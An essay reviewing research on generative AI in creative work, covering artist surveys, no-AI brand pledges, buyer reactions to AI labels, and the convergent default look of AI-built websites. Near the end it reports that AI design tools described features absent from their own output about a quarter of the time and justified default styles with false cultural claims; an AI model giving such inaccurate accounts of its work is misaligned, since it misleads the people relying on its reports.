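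A scientific illustrator called being caught with AI art "a death sentence" and said art directors would immediately blacklist the artist. The reputational risk also affects people who never use AI. One artist now records the making of most pieces as proof, after seeing others falsely accused.

One illustrator's publishing clients strictly forbid AI, while the advertising clients mind it less. Other clients worry about copyright and confidentiality agreements. A few artists benefit from the spread of AI images. One illustrator and printmaker said it had brought in more customers who want handmade things. Some companies have responded to that preference by publicly promising to avoid AI.

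About a third of the artists said that superiors or clients encouraged them to use AI, about a third said they were discouraged from using it, and 32% reported neither. Those who were discouraged were mostly freelancers or dealt directly with clients, while those who were encouraged tended to have ordinary jobs in which managers wanted efficiency. One worker's former boss had said that employees who wanted a future in the company needed to "embrace Ai", although every department that tried it had reported mixed results. An animator said the encouragement was so strong that it felt mandatory. A third of the artists also said that people now expected their work sooner.

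In the sample, 99% dislike generative AI and 15% use it at least sometimes, so nearly all of its users dislike it. Many of these users said an employer had pressed them to use it or a client had used it first.

### Professionals who report gains

Of the artists, 54% said generative AI had reduced their income. By contrast, 66% of respondents to a survey in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) reported higher earnings from using AI. Contra, a network of independent creative professionals, ran that survey in November 2025 among its own members and paid each respondent $350. The 50 respondents worked in design, video, development and content, and only one reported no AI support at all. The sample was far from random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

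The result still shows that some professionals do well with AI, and that those who do are also selective. Twenty-seven of the 50 said AI supported between 1% and 25% of their creative process, and another 16 said between 25% and 50%. Most (80%) thought AI would enhance creativity, while 24% expected AI to commoditise it.

Hopkins and colleagues then based their benchmark on the survey's findings about how creatives work. Twenty-eight professionals judged the output of AI models on 93 prompts. The prompts covered landing pages, desktop apps, ad images, brand images and product videos at the ideation, mockup and refinement stages. For each prompt, the judges saw the work of four models without knowing which was which. They chose between results in pairs, rated each result from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the prompt, usability and visual appeal, and wrote down their reasons.

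The researchers measured agreement among the judges with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For ad images, it rose from 0.35 at ideation to 0.55 at refinement, as judges turned to things they could check, such as typography and contrast. For landing pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the last stage, all four models made acceptable pages, and judges went by personal taste.

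The comments on product videos suggest one reason designers use AI less late in a project. Many refinement prompts asked for a small, targeted edit, but the models added elements nobody had requested. Such additions might be welcome during brainstorming, but in the final phase they make more work for the designer.

Hopkins and colleagues write that models tend to converge on an average, and that creatives may be frustrated less by bad work than by "undifferentiated work". Their benchmark doesn't test for this convergence, because the judges scored the quality of each output but not how closely the outputs resembled one another.

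### The 52% of designers in Dezeen

DIGIT Lab, a research centre at the University of Exeter, surveyed 500 creative professionals in the UK and asked them directly about sameness. Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity* reports that 81% of designers think AI dulls creativity, compared with 63% of writers and journalists. It also reports that 52% of designers use AI, compared with 94% of creatives overall.

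DIGIT Lab described the same results in two ways. *Four in five designers (81%) say AI dulls creativity* (2026) reports that 81% of designers say AI "dulls" creativity, while *'Human Imagination Won't Survive On Autopilot,' Warn Digital Innovation Experts* (2026) reports that the same 81% say it "homogenises" creativity. These are different claims, and neither release prints the question that designers answered.

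Dezeen does print the question behind another figure. It asked whether AI work "often feels homogenised and less likely to connect with audiences" than human work, and 78% of all respondents agreed. The wording suggests the answer and combines two questions, so someone who found AI work varied but less likely to connect with audiences could not have answered accurately.

The 52% is also hard to reconcile with the 94%. Even if every other respondent used AI, the overall rate could reach 94% only if designers made up 12.5% of the sample or less. That is at most 62 of the 500 respondents, and a figure from 62 people has a margin of error of about 12 points. It seems likelier that the two percentages come from different questions, because the releases also say that only two-thirds of Gen Z creatives use AI tools, again far below 94%. The releases do not say how many designers took part or how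 DIGIT Lab recruited them. The 52% is therefore weak evidence against the 79.7% from the larger survey, although a difference between British designers and that survey's largely Iranian sample would not be surprising.

In the survey, 81% of the designers think AI dulls or homogenises creativity, and 52% use it. If both percentages describe the same people, at least 33% of the designers hold that view and also use AI, because the two figures add up to 133%.

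## Companies that promise work made without AI

A minority of companies publicly promise not to use AI. Bradley (2026), in *Marketing's upper middle embraces AI creative production*, reports that making ads with AI at scale is becoming common even for companies without the largest budgets. 虎嗅's *从欧莱雅到联合利华* (2026), a Chinese business article whose title means "From L'Oréal to Unilever", cites a figure from Jasper, which sells AI marketing software, that 91% of marketing teams use AI regularly.

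### What four companies ruled out

Dove (2024), Unilever's soap and skincare brand, promised in April 2024 never to use AI in place of real people in its advertising. Its marketing chief, Alessandro Manfredi, described this as a pledge "to never use AI in our communications", but the promise is much narrower and still allows Dove to generate a bathroom, a bottle or a slogan. Dove also published guidelines for getting more representative pictures of women from image generators.

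Aerie, an underwear and clothing brand owned by American Eagle Outfitters, stopped retouching its models in 2014. In October 2025 it added a promise never to use AI-generated people or bodies in its marketing. Partners and creators who work with the brand must promise the same, according to Kiefer in *Aerie Rejects AI in Ads, Vowing to Stay ‘100% Real’*. Zwieglinska reports in *Pamela Anderson fronts Aerie’s anti-AI push as it bans generated bodies* that Aerie still allows AI in media buying, analytics and performance marketing (ads paid for by results). Marketing chief Stacey McCormick implied in an interview for Marketing Brew's *Aerie doubles down on its no-AI pledge in its latest campaign* (2026) that the brand won't use generated pictures of its clothes either.

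Procreate, which makes drawing and animation apps, promises "No generative AI" in *AI is not our future*, though it grants that machine learning in general has a lot of merit. The promise covers its apps, not the pictures made with them. Procreate has no access to its users' drawings, so it could not stop an artist from importing an AI image and painting over it.

L'Oréal's promise is the narrowest of the four. Its *Responsible advertising & marketing communications policy* forbids lifelike AI-generated faces, bodies, hair and skin when they "support/enhance product benefits". This wording seems to allow a generated face in a film that makes no claim about a product, although the article in 虎嗅 describes the policy as a ban on lifelike AI people in all the company's public communications. Thousands of L'Oréal staff use an in-house system, CreAItech, to make images, video and sound with generative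 AI.

Lego also stressed in 2026 that its World Cup advertisement was handmade without AI, after earlier apologising for some of its own uses of AI, 虎嗅 reports. In January a games publisher refused to work with developers who use any AI. Techdirt's *Game Publisher Bans Working With Devs That Use Any AI* (2026) argues that the publisher should have banned only bad uses. Coca-Cola moved away from AI-generated holiday ads after a backlash, but did not promise to avoid AI. Kelly (2026) describes its 2026 campaign, which shows family and friends enjoying the season, in *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*.

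Dove, Aerie and Procreate still stood by their promises in 2026. The closest case to a reversal is Affinity, a family of design programs popular with people who disliked Adobe's subscriptions. Canva bought it in 2024 and made four pledges to its users, including one to keep selling permanent licences. When users asked in October 2025 whether generative AI was coming, the company would say only that it "believes in choice", according to CG Channel's *Why has Serif stopped selling its Affinity software?* (2025). The relaunched program was free, but its generative AI features required a paid Canva plan, as Slashdot's *Affinity's Image-Editing Apps Go 'Freemium' in First Major Post-Canva Update* reports. Affinity had not promised to stay free of AI, so it broke no pledge on that point.

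### Where sameness comes into their reasons

Procreate describes generative AI as built on theft and as a moral threat to human creativity. Its chief executive, James Cuda, told customers in a video that he didn't like what AI was doing to artists (Fortune, 2024). He didn't complain that AI pictures look alike. Nearly all the artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues disliked generative AI, and Procreate sells its drawing app to people like them.

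L'Oréal's ban is part of a policy that also forbids misleading pictures of what a product can do. A generated face can't show that a cream works, because it isn't a picture of someone who has used it. The policy's only rule about resemblance is that staff should avoid AI output that mimics protected works, trademarks or people, which is a legal precaution.

Dove comes closest to complaining about sameness, though its subject is women's bodies, not design. The main reason it gives for its promise is women's wellbeing. In a survey of more than 33,000 people in 20 countries that Dove commissioned, about one woman in three felt pressure to change her appearance because of what she saw online, even when she knew it was fake or AI-generated. Unilever's *20 years on* adds that AI images "so far" lack representation and keep repeating one narrow ideal of beauty. This is a claim about sameness within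 a single model's output, and Unilever supports it with one generated picture and no measurement. Dove's prompt guidelines are also based on the assumption that better prompts produce more varied images of women. If the guidelines work, they resolve the complaint about sameness but not the objection to replacing real women.

Aerie's main reasons are trust and authenticity, and McCormick also wants to protect the craft of photography. She cares about distinctiveness too, but she means the brand's. When everything is generated, she argues, "realness becomes rare". She hopes that other brands will follow Aerie and that Aerie will stand out, but the more brands follow, the less Aerie can stand out. Her one remark about pictures looking alike is about her teenage daughter, who suspected a dress shop of using an AI-generated model because the same woman appeared in ten dresses in the same pose.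 The repetition bothered her daughter because she could no longer tell how a dress would fit.

Commentators such as 虎嗅 argue that cheap, uniform AI material has lost its reputation and that a brand now signals quality by rejecting it. This plausibly explains why the promises sell, but neither 虎嗅 nor the companies compared any advertisements to see how alike they were.

### How buyers respond to the label and to the look

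A buyer may value a picture less because someone tells her that AI made it, or because it looks AI-made to her. The evidence for these two effects comes from different kinds of study.

Abel and Johnson (2025) tested how an AI label affects readers in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. They gave 654 people part of a short story written by AI, telling half that AI wrote it and the other half that a human author, Jason Brown, did. Readers who knew about the AI found the story less authentic and less evocative. But the two groups spent the same time reading, and were willing to give up as much of their pay for taking part, and do as much extra work, to finish the story. Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) notes that 40% of participants had said they would pay less for an AI story.

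Abel and Johnson found a gap between what people say and what they pay, which is a reason to heavily discount surveys such as *Struggle Premium* (2026), in which 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Their result rests on a single story, though, and someone halfway through it may pay to find out how it ends, whoever wrote it.

Experiments on labels usually show everyone the same item and change only what people are told about it, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out. This isolates the effect of the label, but it can't show whether it matters who actually made the item.

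*Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experimental market in which people could buy games designed by humans or by AI. Buyers were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for the AI games when they did not know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when the researchers told them clearly. Buyers who had to guess the designer could not tell the two kinds apart.

The 0.8-cent difference between the two groups is far from statistically significant (p = 0.79), and the researchers conclude that buyers have no intrinsic preference for human work. But that p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents in either direction, so the label could have removed most of the premium or nearly doubled it. The evidence is firmer that buyers still preferred the AI games after learning that no human had designed them.

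A label may matter more when buyers are already suspicious. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an experiment with identical, human-written Airbnb profiles. Readers trusted a profile less when the researchers attributed it to AI, but only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of AI and human profiles. Shoppers now expect such a mixture in most advertising, so a promise not to use AI can address a suspicion they already have.

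Researchers at Columbia, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere studied the AI look by comparing real ads on the advertising network Taboola. According to MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones*, the sample was 4,633 ads from 202 brands, shown over one month in the second half of 2023. Viewers clicked on 0.76% of the AI-generated ads and 0.65% of the human-made ones, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Marketing-Interactive reports that ads people took for AI work did worse whether or not AI had made them, and that AI ads people took for human work did best of all. According to a summary by TUM, people thought that about 59% of the AI ads could be human-made, and vivid colours were one of the things that gave AI away.

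This was not a randomised experiment, so the ads that looked like AI may have been worse ads anyway. The images are also three years old, and today's generators produce fewer tell-tale signs. The penalty for looking AI-made may be just as large now but affect far fewer AI ads.

A large, clear human face was among the strongest cues that an ad was human-made, and the AI ads were more likely than the human ones to include one. Dove and Aerie have therefore given up the kind of AI image that seems to work best in ads, but their promises still allow other kinds that work well, such as landscapes. In a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company, AI-generated landscape backgrounds drew clicks from 0.98% of viewers, against 0.65% for a professional designer's work, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign*.

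When pictures have no label, it is hard to separate how much people like them from who they think made them. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, at least a third chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made. Perhaps people enjoy a picture more if they think a human made it, or perhaps they assume that anything so good must be human-made. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it did not measure payments.

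None of these experiments tests the reason McCormick gives for Aerie's promise. People buy a story or a game for itself, but they use a photograph of a bra to judge the bra. A shopper may sensibly distrust a generated photograph even if she doesn't care about human craft. An experiment on clothing would have to measure purchases and returns as well as liking.

### When a promise tells buyers something

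Economists use the word signal for an action that reveals something a buyer cannot see. A signal works only if it is easier to send for those who have the hidden quality than for those who are faking it. Anyone can type a no-AI promise on a website, so the promise is informative only if companies that would rather use AI would find it hard to keep and risky to break.

The risk can be put in one line. Let *s* be what a company would save by secretly using AI, *q* the chance that somebody catches it, and *L* what it would lose if caught. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

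$$qL > s$$

If a retailer could save $2 million by generating its models with AI but would lose $20 million in sales after a scandal, its promise not to do so is believable when the chance of discovery is above 10%. Making the promise increases the potential loss, because customers forgive a broken pledge less easily than a practice the company never denied. Aerie would have a lot to lose, since its annual sales are $2 billion, up from $225 million in 2010 (Fortune, 2026), and much of that growth followed its promise not to retouch models.

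Better image generators increase *s*, so a company that keeps its promise gives up more and shows more commitment. But they also reduce *q*, because a fake is harder to spot.

Critics are partly right that these promises are marketing. Aerie's post about the pledge became its most popular on Instagram, and the brand then built a film around it, starring the actor Pamela Anderson. Aerie's sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 23% higher than a year before, though without a comparison nobody can say how much the pledge contributed. Dove's sales growth in 2023 was its best in more than a decade, but that was the year before it ruled out AI. A promise can be both profitable and sincere, and it can only work as a signal if honest companies gain from making it. A more damaging objection is that Dove and Aerie gave up little, since both had built their brands on real women years earlier. The Conversation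 also points out that Dermalogica, another Unilever brand, has used a virtual human in staff training, so Dove's promise reveals little about its parent company.

### Proving that no one used AI

Looking at the finished work is a poor way to check such a promise. In the test that Chen and colleagues analysed, the median person classified 60% of the pictures correctly. If one in ten pictures in a brand's campaigns were AI-made, and a viewer classified 60% of each kind correctly, only about one in seven of the pictures she labelled AI-made would actually be AI-made. Errors like these lead to false accusations, which some illustrators now guard against by recording themselves at work.

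Records of how a work was made are better evidence. A photo shoot leaves contracts, invoices, original camera files and a model who can confirm she was there. Aerie prints "shot by real people" on its campaign and publishes behind-the-scenes material, but the company chooses what to show. An outside inspector with access to the files would be more convincing, though they would still struggle to rule out a small AI edit made afterwards, or to vouch for every creator who posts for the brand from an app with built-in AI editing. The essay *Dream machine* (2026) argues that audiences pay extra for work whose human authorship "can be verified", which leaves out most work that people make by hand.

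How easy a promise is to check depends on its wording. Anyone who opens Procreate can see whether it has a button for generating images. The records of a shoot can show whether Aerie followed its rule about bodies. L'Oréal's rule depends on whether a picture supports a claim about a product, and honest people could disagree about that. The games publisher has the hardest promise to check, because a ban on any AI also covers a developer's private questions to a chatbot, which leave no trace in the game.

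## The default look of AI-built websites

Before generative AI reached designers, Goree, Crandall and colleagues measured how closely homepages resembled one another between 2003 and 2019 in *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design* (2021).

### Layouts converged before generative AI

The researchers took old copies of homepages from the Internet Archive and rendered each as an image. The pages came from three collections: large American public companies, the most visited sites in Alexa's traffic rankings, and nominees for the Webby Awards. This produced 227,802 images of 10,482 sites. The most detailed results concern 100 companies whose homepages the Archive had saved at least every 15 days. For each 15-day period, they compared every pair of the 100 homepages, about two million comparisons in total.

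No standard measure predicts how alike two pages will look to a person, so they used three distances with different weaknesses:

- **Layout.** Software cut each page into nested rectangles along its gaps and blocks of solid colour. The distance between two pages was the amount of inserting, deleting and resizing needed to turn one set of rectangles into the other.
- **Colour.** They recorded how much of each page each colour covered. The distance was the work of shifting one page's colours, pixel by pixel, until they matched the other's, so beige counts as close to white and far from navy.
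- **Overall look.** They trained a neural network to recognise which of the 100 companies a page belonged to. For any page, the network gives 100 numbers, one for its resemblance to each company, and the distance is the gap between two such lists.

Pages grew more varied until 2007 and then more alike. Among the 100 companies, the average layout distance fell by 44% between 2010 and 2019, the colour distance by 32% from 2008, and the distance in overall look by 30% from 2007. The paper's abstract puts the fall for layouts more cautiously at "over 30%". Layouts also converged among the popular sites and the award nominees, but their colour distances rose slightly. The evidence for convergence is therefore strong for layout and mixed for colour.

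The companies' colours converged mainly because photographs and off-white backgrounds replaced plain white and solid colours. Off-white became more common in all three collections between 2004 and 2016, about ten years before critics began to treat it as a sign of AI.

Goree and colleagues looked for causes in the pages' code. The code that companies wrote themselves had become less alike, but the companies increasingly used the same libraries, packages of ready-made code for things like menus, buttons and grids. Over time, similarity in overall look rose and fell with the overlap in libraries (a correlation of 0.77). Pairs of sites that both used Bootstrap, a free library that Twitter developed, had noticeably more similar layouts than other pairs. But pairs that shared jQuery, by far the most common library, had slightly less similar layouts.

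Bootstrap can't be the whole explanation, though. Only 287 of the 65,703 pairs in that analysis (0.4%) shared it, so even if those pairs had been identical, the average distance over all pairs would have fallen by less than half a percent. Its conventions may also have influenced designers who never installed it.

Mobile phones are the other proposed cause. Convergence began around the release of the first iPhone in 2007, and the monthly similarity of the sites correlated at 0.84 with the share of them that adapted to small screens. But almost any two things that rise steadily through the same decade will correlate strongly, so this is weak evidence by itself. Interviews with 11 experienced web designers make the link more believable. The researchers didn't ask them directly about sameness, to avoid prompting the answer. The designers found it tedious to make a page rearrange itself for every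 screen, which frameworks such as Bootstrap do automatically. Two pointed to Google's decision in 2015 to favour pages that display well on phones. One recalled engineers moving into web design between about 2012 and 2014 and relying on the frameworks' defaults because they had little design experience.

The series stops in 2019 and covers mainly the American, English-language web. Any rise in similarity since then may partly continue this older trend.

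hipuku (2026), in *The Default Is Not a Design Decision*, follows the same convergence in business software and adds causes that are not in the code. Apple's App Store made it risky to depart from Apple's conventions, because a reviewer might reject the app. Investors trusted products that looked like Stripe or Notion. Figma, the program in which most interface designers now work, let anyone copy thousands of finished component sets in a few clicks. Each of these choices made sense for the team that made it.

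### From indigo to cream

An early case of repetitive AI output also came from Figma, which in June 2024 launched Make Designs, a feature that drew app screens from a prompt. It withdrew the feature in early July, hipuku recounts, after the designer Andy Allen showed that repeated requests for a weather app produced designs very close to Apple's own. Figma's Noah Levin blamed two component sets that the company had commissioned for the feature and not checked properly, rather than the model's training. A model's default, the choice it makes when the request leaves it open, can therefore come from the materials and instructions a company gives it as well as from the model itself.

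Purple was the first look that people widely associated with AI-built websites. Tailwind, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, came with example buttons in indigo. In August 2025 its creator, Adam Wathan, joked that his indigo default had spread to every interface AI made. Developers had copied those examples into many sites, and models learn from such sites, so the color plausibly did spread this way.

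Three months later Anthropic, which makes one of those models, said much the same in *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025). It wrote that a model asked for a landing page without further guidance will almost always choose the typeface Inter, a purple gradient on white and very little animation, which makes pages instantly recognisable as AI work and undermines a company's brand. Its remedy was a "skill", a file of instructions that its model, Claude, loads only when a task calls for it. The design skill is about 400 tokens (word fragments) long and tells Claude to avoid overused typefaces and purple gradients, to choose a few dominant colours with sharp accents, and to make unexpected choices that suit the context.

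By mid-2026 critics were describing a different look. In a May post on the blog of CodePen, a site where web developers share code, the writer immediately recognised the pages of an airport café and another restaurant in Bend, Oregon, as Claude's work. The signs were a heading with one word in italics, a tiny label in capitals above it, a solid button beside an outlined one, and boxes that move when the pointer passes over them. The writer thought this look was more widespread than Bootstrap or the purple gradient had ever been, and that it seemed to have started around the time Anthropic released its design skill.

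In July the web developer Jim Nielsen wrote in *The AI Aesthetic* that he now associates AI with beige and cream backgrounds, orange accents and serif typefaces, among other things. WIRED's *AI Has Come for Serif Fonts* reports that people online call the style "tasteslop". Keya Vadgama, a designer who writes about type, told the magazine that serifs suggest handwriting and that AI companies adopt them to look warmer. Anthropic, Runway, Perplexity and Manus all use serifs in their products and branding. Ali Qadeer, who chairs graphic design at the Ontario College of Art and Design, thinks the brownish background of Claude's interface imitates a book page and so gains some of the trust people place in print. The article does not explain why the same style also appears on other businesses' sites, such as a restaurant's.

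Some site owners knowingly chose the look. cate.blog's *WordPress + Claude* (2026) describes a redesign with Claude Design, the design tool Anthropic launched in April 2026. The owner had wanted something "more visually distinctive" and was pleased with the result, but conceded that it had the familiar italics. The owner of joost.blog asked the same tool for directions, received a journal-style layout with large serifs and numbered sections, and immediately stopped looking at other layouts. Choosing the colours took much longer, and the owner tried many palettes before settling on a parchment background and dusk blue with a terracotta accent.

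These accounts show that several experienced people recognise a style, but none of those people counted how common it is. AI-built sites in other styles go unnoticed, and a human-made site with a cream background might be wrongly counted as evidence. Most of the accounts concern one company's model, so they are evidence that a single model's sites look alike.

*Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the output of different AI tools is. It gave 24 briefs to ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt and compared the 120 resulting interfaces. The tools had to write plain code without outside libraries, which removes the cause of sameness that Goree and colleagues had found most important. The paper concluded that the tools converge on overall look and layout and vary more in colour.

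Their numbers do not quite support the word "converge". The average layout distance between pairs of tools ranged from 0.181 to 0.211, so the five tools were about equally far apart, but not necessarily close together. The study can't show whether 0.2 is close without human designers' answers to the same briefs to compare against.

Imteyaz and colleagues used the same kind of colour-distance measure as Goree and colleagues, on screenshots of the same size, so the results can be roughly compared. The average distance between pairs of AI tools ranged from 20.6 to 39.7, while the corporate homepages of 2016 averaged about 33. The two teams may have computed the measure differently in detail, but if the figures are comparable, five tools answering one brief differed in colour about as much as homepages of unrelated companies did. That is more variety than talk of a single AI palette would suggest,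 although the tools' makers have updated them since, and a shared cream look could have developed afterwards.

### How a ban on one default makes another

Anthropic's instructions for avoiding the default look forbid Inter, Roboto, Open Sans, Lato and the fonts that come with the computer, and suggest nine alternatives, including Space Grotesk and at least three serifs. The longer, general version says that the model still tends to settle on Space Grotesk across different pages, and tells it to "think outside the box". Anthropic explains that a model barred from one common choice can fall back on another.

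A made-up example shows the effect of a ban alone. Suppose a model by default sets 70% of its sites in Inter, 12% in Space Grotesk, 6% in the serif Playfair Display and 1% in each of twelve other typefaces. If someone forbids Inter and the remaining choices keep their proportions, Space Grotesk rises to 12/30, or 40%, Playfair Display to 20%, and each of the others to about 3.3%. The effective number of typefaces, the measure of variety introduced at the start, more than doubles, from about 3.4 to 7.8. But two sites in five now share a typeface that hardly anyone noticed before. If someone then forbids Space Grotesk as well, Playfair Display leads with a third, so in this example bans work slowly and each one creates a new favourite.

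When real instructions name substitutes as well as forbidding choices, they push the model towards a short list, which can undo the gain in variety. In the toy example, if the instructions led the model to choose Space Grotesk or Playfair Display nine times out of ten, the effective number of fonts would fall back below 3.4.

General instructions to be original have a different weakness. A model normally starts each request without a record of the pages it has made for other people, so it cannot check whether earlier customers got the same "unexpected" typeface, as a human designer could by looking at her portfolio. When asked for a distinctive font, it tends to give everybody much the same one. If a company puts one set of instructions into its product, all its customers move to the new default at about the same time.

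Claude Design's instructions suggest how the default look may change next. Shortly after the launch, Linas Valiukas described in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* the 30,240 characters of instructions that the tool sent through the browser while building a website. Fraunces, a serif, had been added to their list of overused typefaces.

| | What the instructions forbid | What the model chose instead |
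|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Inter, Roboto, Open Sans, Lato and system fonts; purple gradients on white | Space Grotesk, repeatedly |
| Valiukas on Claude Design, April 2026 | Inter, Roboto, Arial, Fraunces and system fonts; heavy gradients; rounded boxes with a coloured left edge | Instrument Serif, Figtree and JetBrains Mono, in bone, ink and terracotta (one site) |

The rules that apply when the user has expressed no preference may also contribute to the cream look. They call for slightly tinted whites and blacks and no more than two accent colours, which leads to off-white backgrounds with one or two accents. They don't specify a warm tint or a rust accent, so something else must supply the hue. The site in Valiukas's session was for a business that takes office teams surfing in Portugal, and many human designers would also think of sand and terracotta for that. One session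 can't separate the effect of the brief from the effect of the rules. Anyone with access to the model could do so by running fifty unrelated briefs with the rules and fifty without, then counting the warm backgrounds in each set.

### Designers who changed their own sites

Some designers have responded by changing their own work. According to Simson's *The vibes are off*, Naz Hamid avoided terracotta and serifs when he redesigned his personal site in 2026, so that nobody would wonder whether a machine had made it. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Claude Aesthetic*, Hamid says he looked for what felt "fundamentally me" and found it in blueprints, selvedge denim and indigo dyes. He had used blues before but had since dropped them. A year earlier, indigo had been the telltale colour of AI design, so the same palette would have invited the suspicion he wanted to avoid.

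Nick Simson, another designer with a personal site, says he cannot compete with AI on price or speed and has chosen not to see himself as its competitor. He now takes more care over his design decisions and writing so that his work "resembles something made, not generated". He doesn't name any colour or typeface he gave up. He also notes that not everyone is avoiding the look, citing Joel Dueck, whose web publishing tool openly credits Claude Code for part of its software.

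Ethan Marcotte's redesign is a less clear case. Marcotte coined the term "responsive web design" for pages that rearrange themselves to fit the screen, a technique that Goree and colleagues' interviewees linked to the convergence of layouts. Simson notes that Marcotte cited an article about the AI look when he wrote about his new site. In *My journal*, Marcotte describes adding a statement about how the site uses AI, which he ended by saying he was "very upset I had to write any of this". He did not give up warm colours. Weychert (2026), in *Ethan Marcotte’s redesign*, calls the site beautiful and admires its inventive grid and the red, orange and yellow watercolour at the top. Orange apparently doesn't make a page look generated when the rest of the design is this distinctive.

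These three designers write about design on their own sites, where they can change a typeface without asking a client. Their examples don't show how many designers have done the same. But when designers abandon the cream look, it becomes a better clue to AI use, and those who keep using it face more suspicion. Suppose AI builds 300 of every 1,000 new sites and gives half of them the cream look, while people build the other 700 and use the look for one in ten. Then 150 of the 220 cream sites, or 68%, come from AI. If people stop using the look on half of their 70 cream sites, AI's share rises to 150 of 185, or 81%, which gives the designers of the remaining 35 even more reason to drop it too.

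Pixel Envy's writer responded "Well, darn" on learning that off-white backgrounds and rusty orange accents now count as signs of AI. He finds it interesting that people are removing any trace of AI from their work, whether a machine or a human put it there. Doing so can make the web more varied or less. Hamid's blues make his site differ more from the cream ones. But a designer who gives up a serif she has used for ten years, because a model now uses it too, loses something that distinguished her. Bootstrap and the iPhone didn't give designers a reason to abandon choices they already liked.

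### Where defaults enter when people build by prompting

A professional can at least recognise a default and choose something else. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, look at people who can't. Vibe coding means describing the website one wants in ordinary language and letting a model write all the code. They collected 63 sources on the practice, 13 of them academic and the rest mainly blog posts and forum threads. One of the researchers also spent a week building websites with six tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Lovable. They divide the process into these stages:

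1. The person picks a tool.
2. The person describes the site, often vaguely: a playful page for children, say.
3. The model writes the code and fills in everything that the description left open.
4. The tool displays the finished page.
5. The person asks for changes, and the model writes a new version, until the person is satisfied.
6. The person publishes the site, if at all.

The defaults enter in the third stage, when the model generates the site. Someone who writes "a website for my café" hasn't chosen a typeface, palette, section order or spacing, so the model has to choose them all. Shin and colleagues concentrate on the stages before and after, when the person describes the site and when she asks for changes, because these are her only chances to make those choices herself.

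The researchers give several reasons why people let those chances pass. Untrained people may take a polished page for expert judgement. The first plausible design fixes people's ideas about what the site should be, as it did for the owner of joost.blog, who saw one layout and stopped looking. The code soon grows too complicated for its owner to edit by hand, and people who have watched a tool break one feature while fixing another become reluctant to ask for anything unusual. These reasons draw on real complaints from people who build sites this way, but the researchers inferred that the problems make websites more uniform and did not compare any sites to check.

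A model's explanation can make a default design look like a deliberate choice. When Shin and colleagues asked for a site for a Japanese retail chain, the result was a minimalist page. The models' explanations attributed this style to Japanese preferences, although Japanese web design tends to pack in far more information. Imteyaz and colleagues had two people check the concrete claims that five tools generated about their own designs, such as a three-column grid, against the finished interfaces. About a quarter of the claimed features were missing. A site owner who reads a confident explanation of the typography has less reason to ask for a different typeface.

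Shin and colleagues propose to slow the process down on purpose, which they call productive friction. Most current tools treat speed from prompt to page as success. A tool with productive friction would interrupt at the moments when a default is about to slip through:

- A person asks for a site for a café in São Paulo. Before writing any code, the tool shows mood boards, some with vivid patterns and some drawing on the city's architecture, and asks which is closer.
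- An employee generates a page for her company. The tool compares it with the company's existing design, points out that the rounded corners and soft shadows are standard ones, and asks whether to use the company's sharp edges.
- Beside the "Generate" button, a menu offers add-on models trained on particular traditions, such as Korean ink painting, and each page carries a label recording which one made it. Future developers could then tell deliberate styles from generic output when they collect pages to train new models.

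They haven't built these tools or tried them on users, but parts of the idea already exist in products. Replit asks for more detail when a prompt is too short. Claude Design's instructions tell the model to ask at least ten questions before it starts and to offer at least three variations. Valiukas considers the questions one of the main reasons for the quality of the result. The surf company's site still came out with serif headlines on bone and terracotta, one of the most common AI palettes. Perhaps the questions were the wrong ones, or perhaps the client wanted terracotta. The owner of joost.blog rejected many palettes before choosing parchment, so adding friction doesn't always prevent the default look.

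The proposed friction transfers a choice from the model to a person, so it increases variety only if people want different things. Someone choosing among six mood boards may pick the one that looks most like other websites, because that is what she expects a website to look like. If every tool shows café owners the same six boards, they will end up with only six kinds of café site. People in a hurry may also switch to a tool that doesn't ask them to choose. An experiment could settle much of this by giving two groups the same brief, one with a tool that asks questions and one with a tool that doesn't, and comparing the variety of the sites and how many people in each group finished.

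### Whether familiar layouts help

Many interface designers would disagree that sameness is a problem. Goree and colleagues decline to say whether the convergence they found is good or bad. Common patterns have often been carefully tested with users, and first-time visitors already know how they work. A framework may include code that makes a page usable with a screen reader, which few small businesses would write for themselves. The interface designers who put AI aside because it invented new buttons similarly wanted repetition within a product.

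The argument has a long history, which hipuku traces. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick showed that people take longer to decide as the number of options grows. Don Norman argued in 1988 that a well-made object signals how to use it. In 2024 the usability expert Jakob Nielsen wrote that people form their expectations from the interfaces they use most often, so they already know how to use one that resembles the rest. Hick's finding is a reason to offer fewer buttons, whatever they look like, and only Nielsen's argument is directly about resemblance.

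hipuku accepts the argument for what an interface does and rejects it for how it looks. Visitors benefit when a button looks like something they can press and the menu is where they expect it. They gain nothing when every company has the same grey text, the same spacing and the same mood, yet teams defend this second kind of consistency with research on the first. The division isn't perfectly clean, since the look of a button is part of how people recognise it. But it is hard to see how a cream background or one italic word in a heading helps anybody find a phone number.

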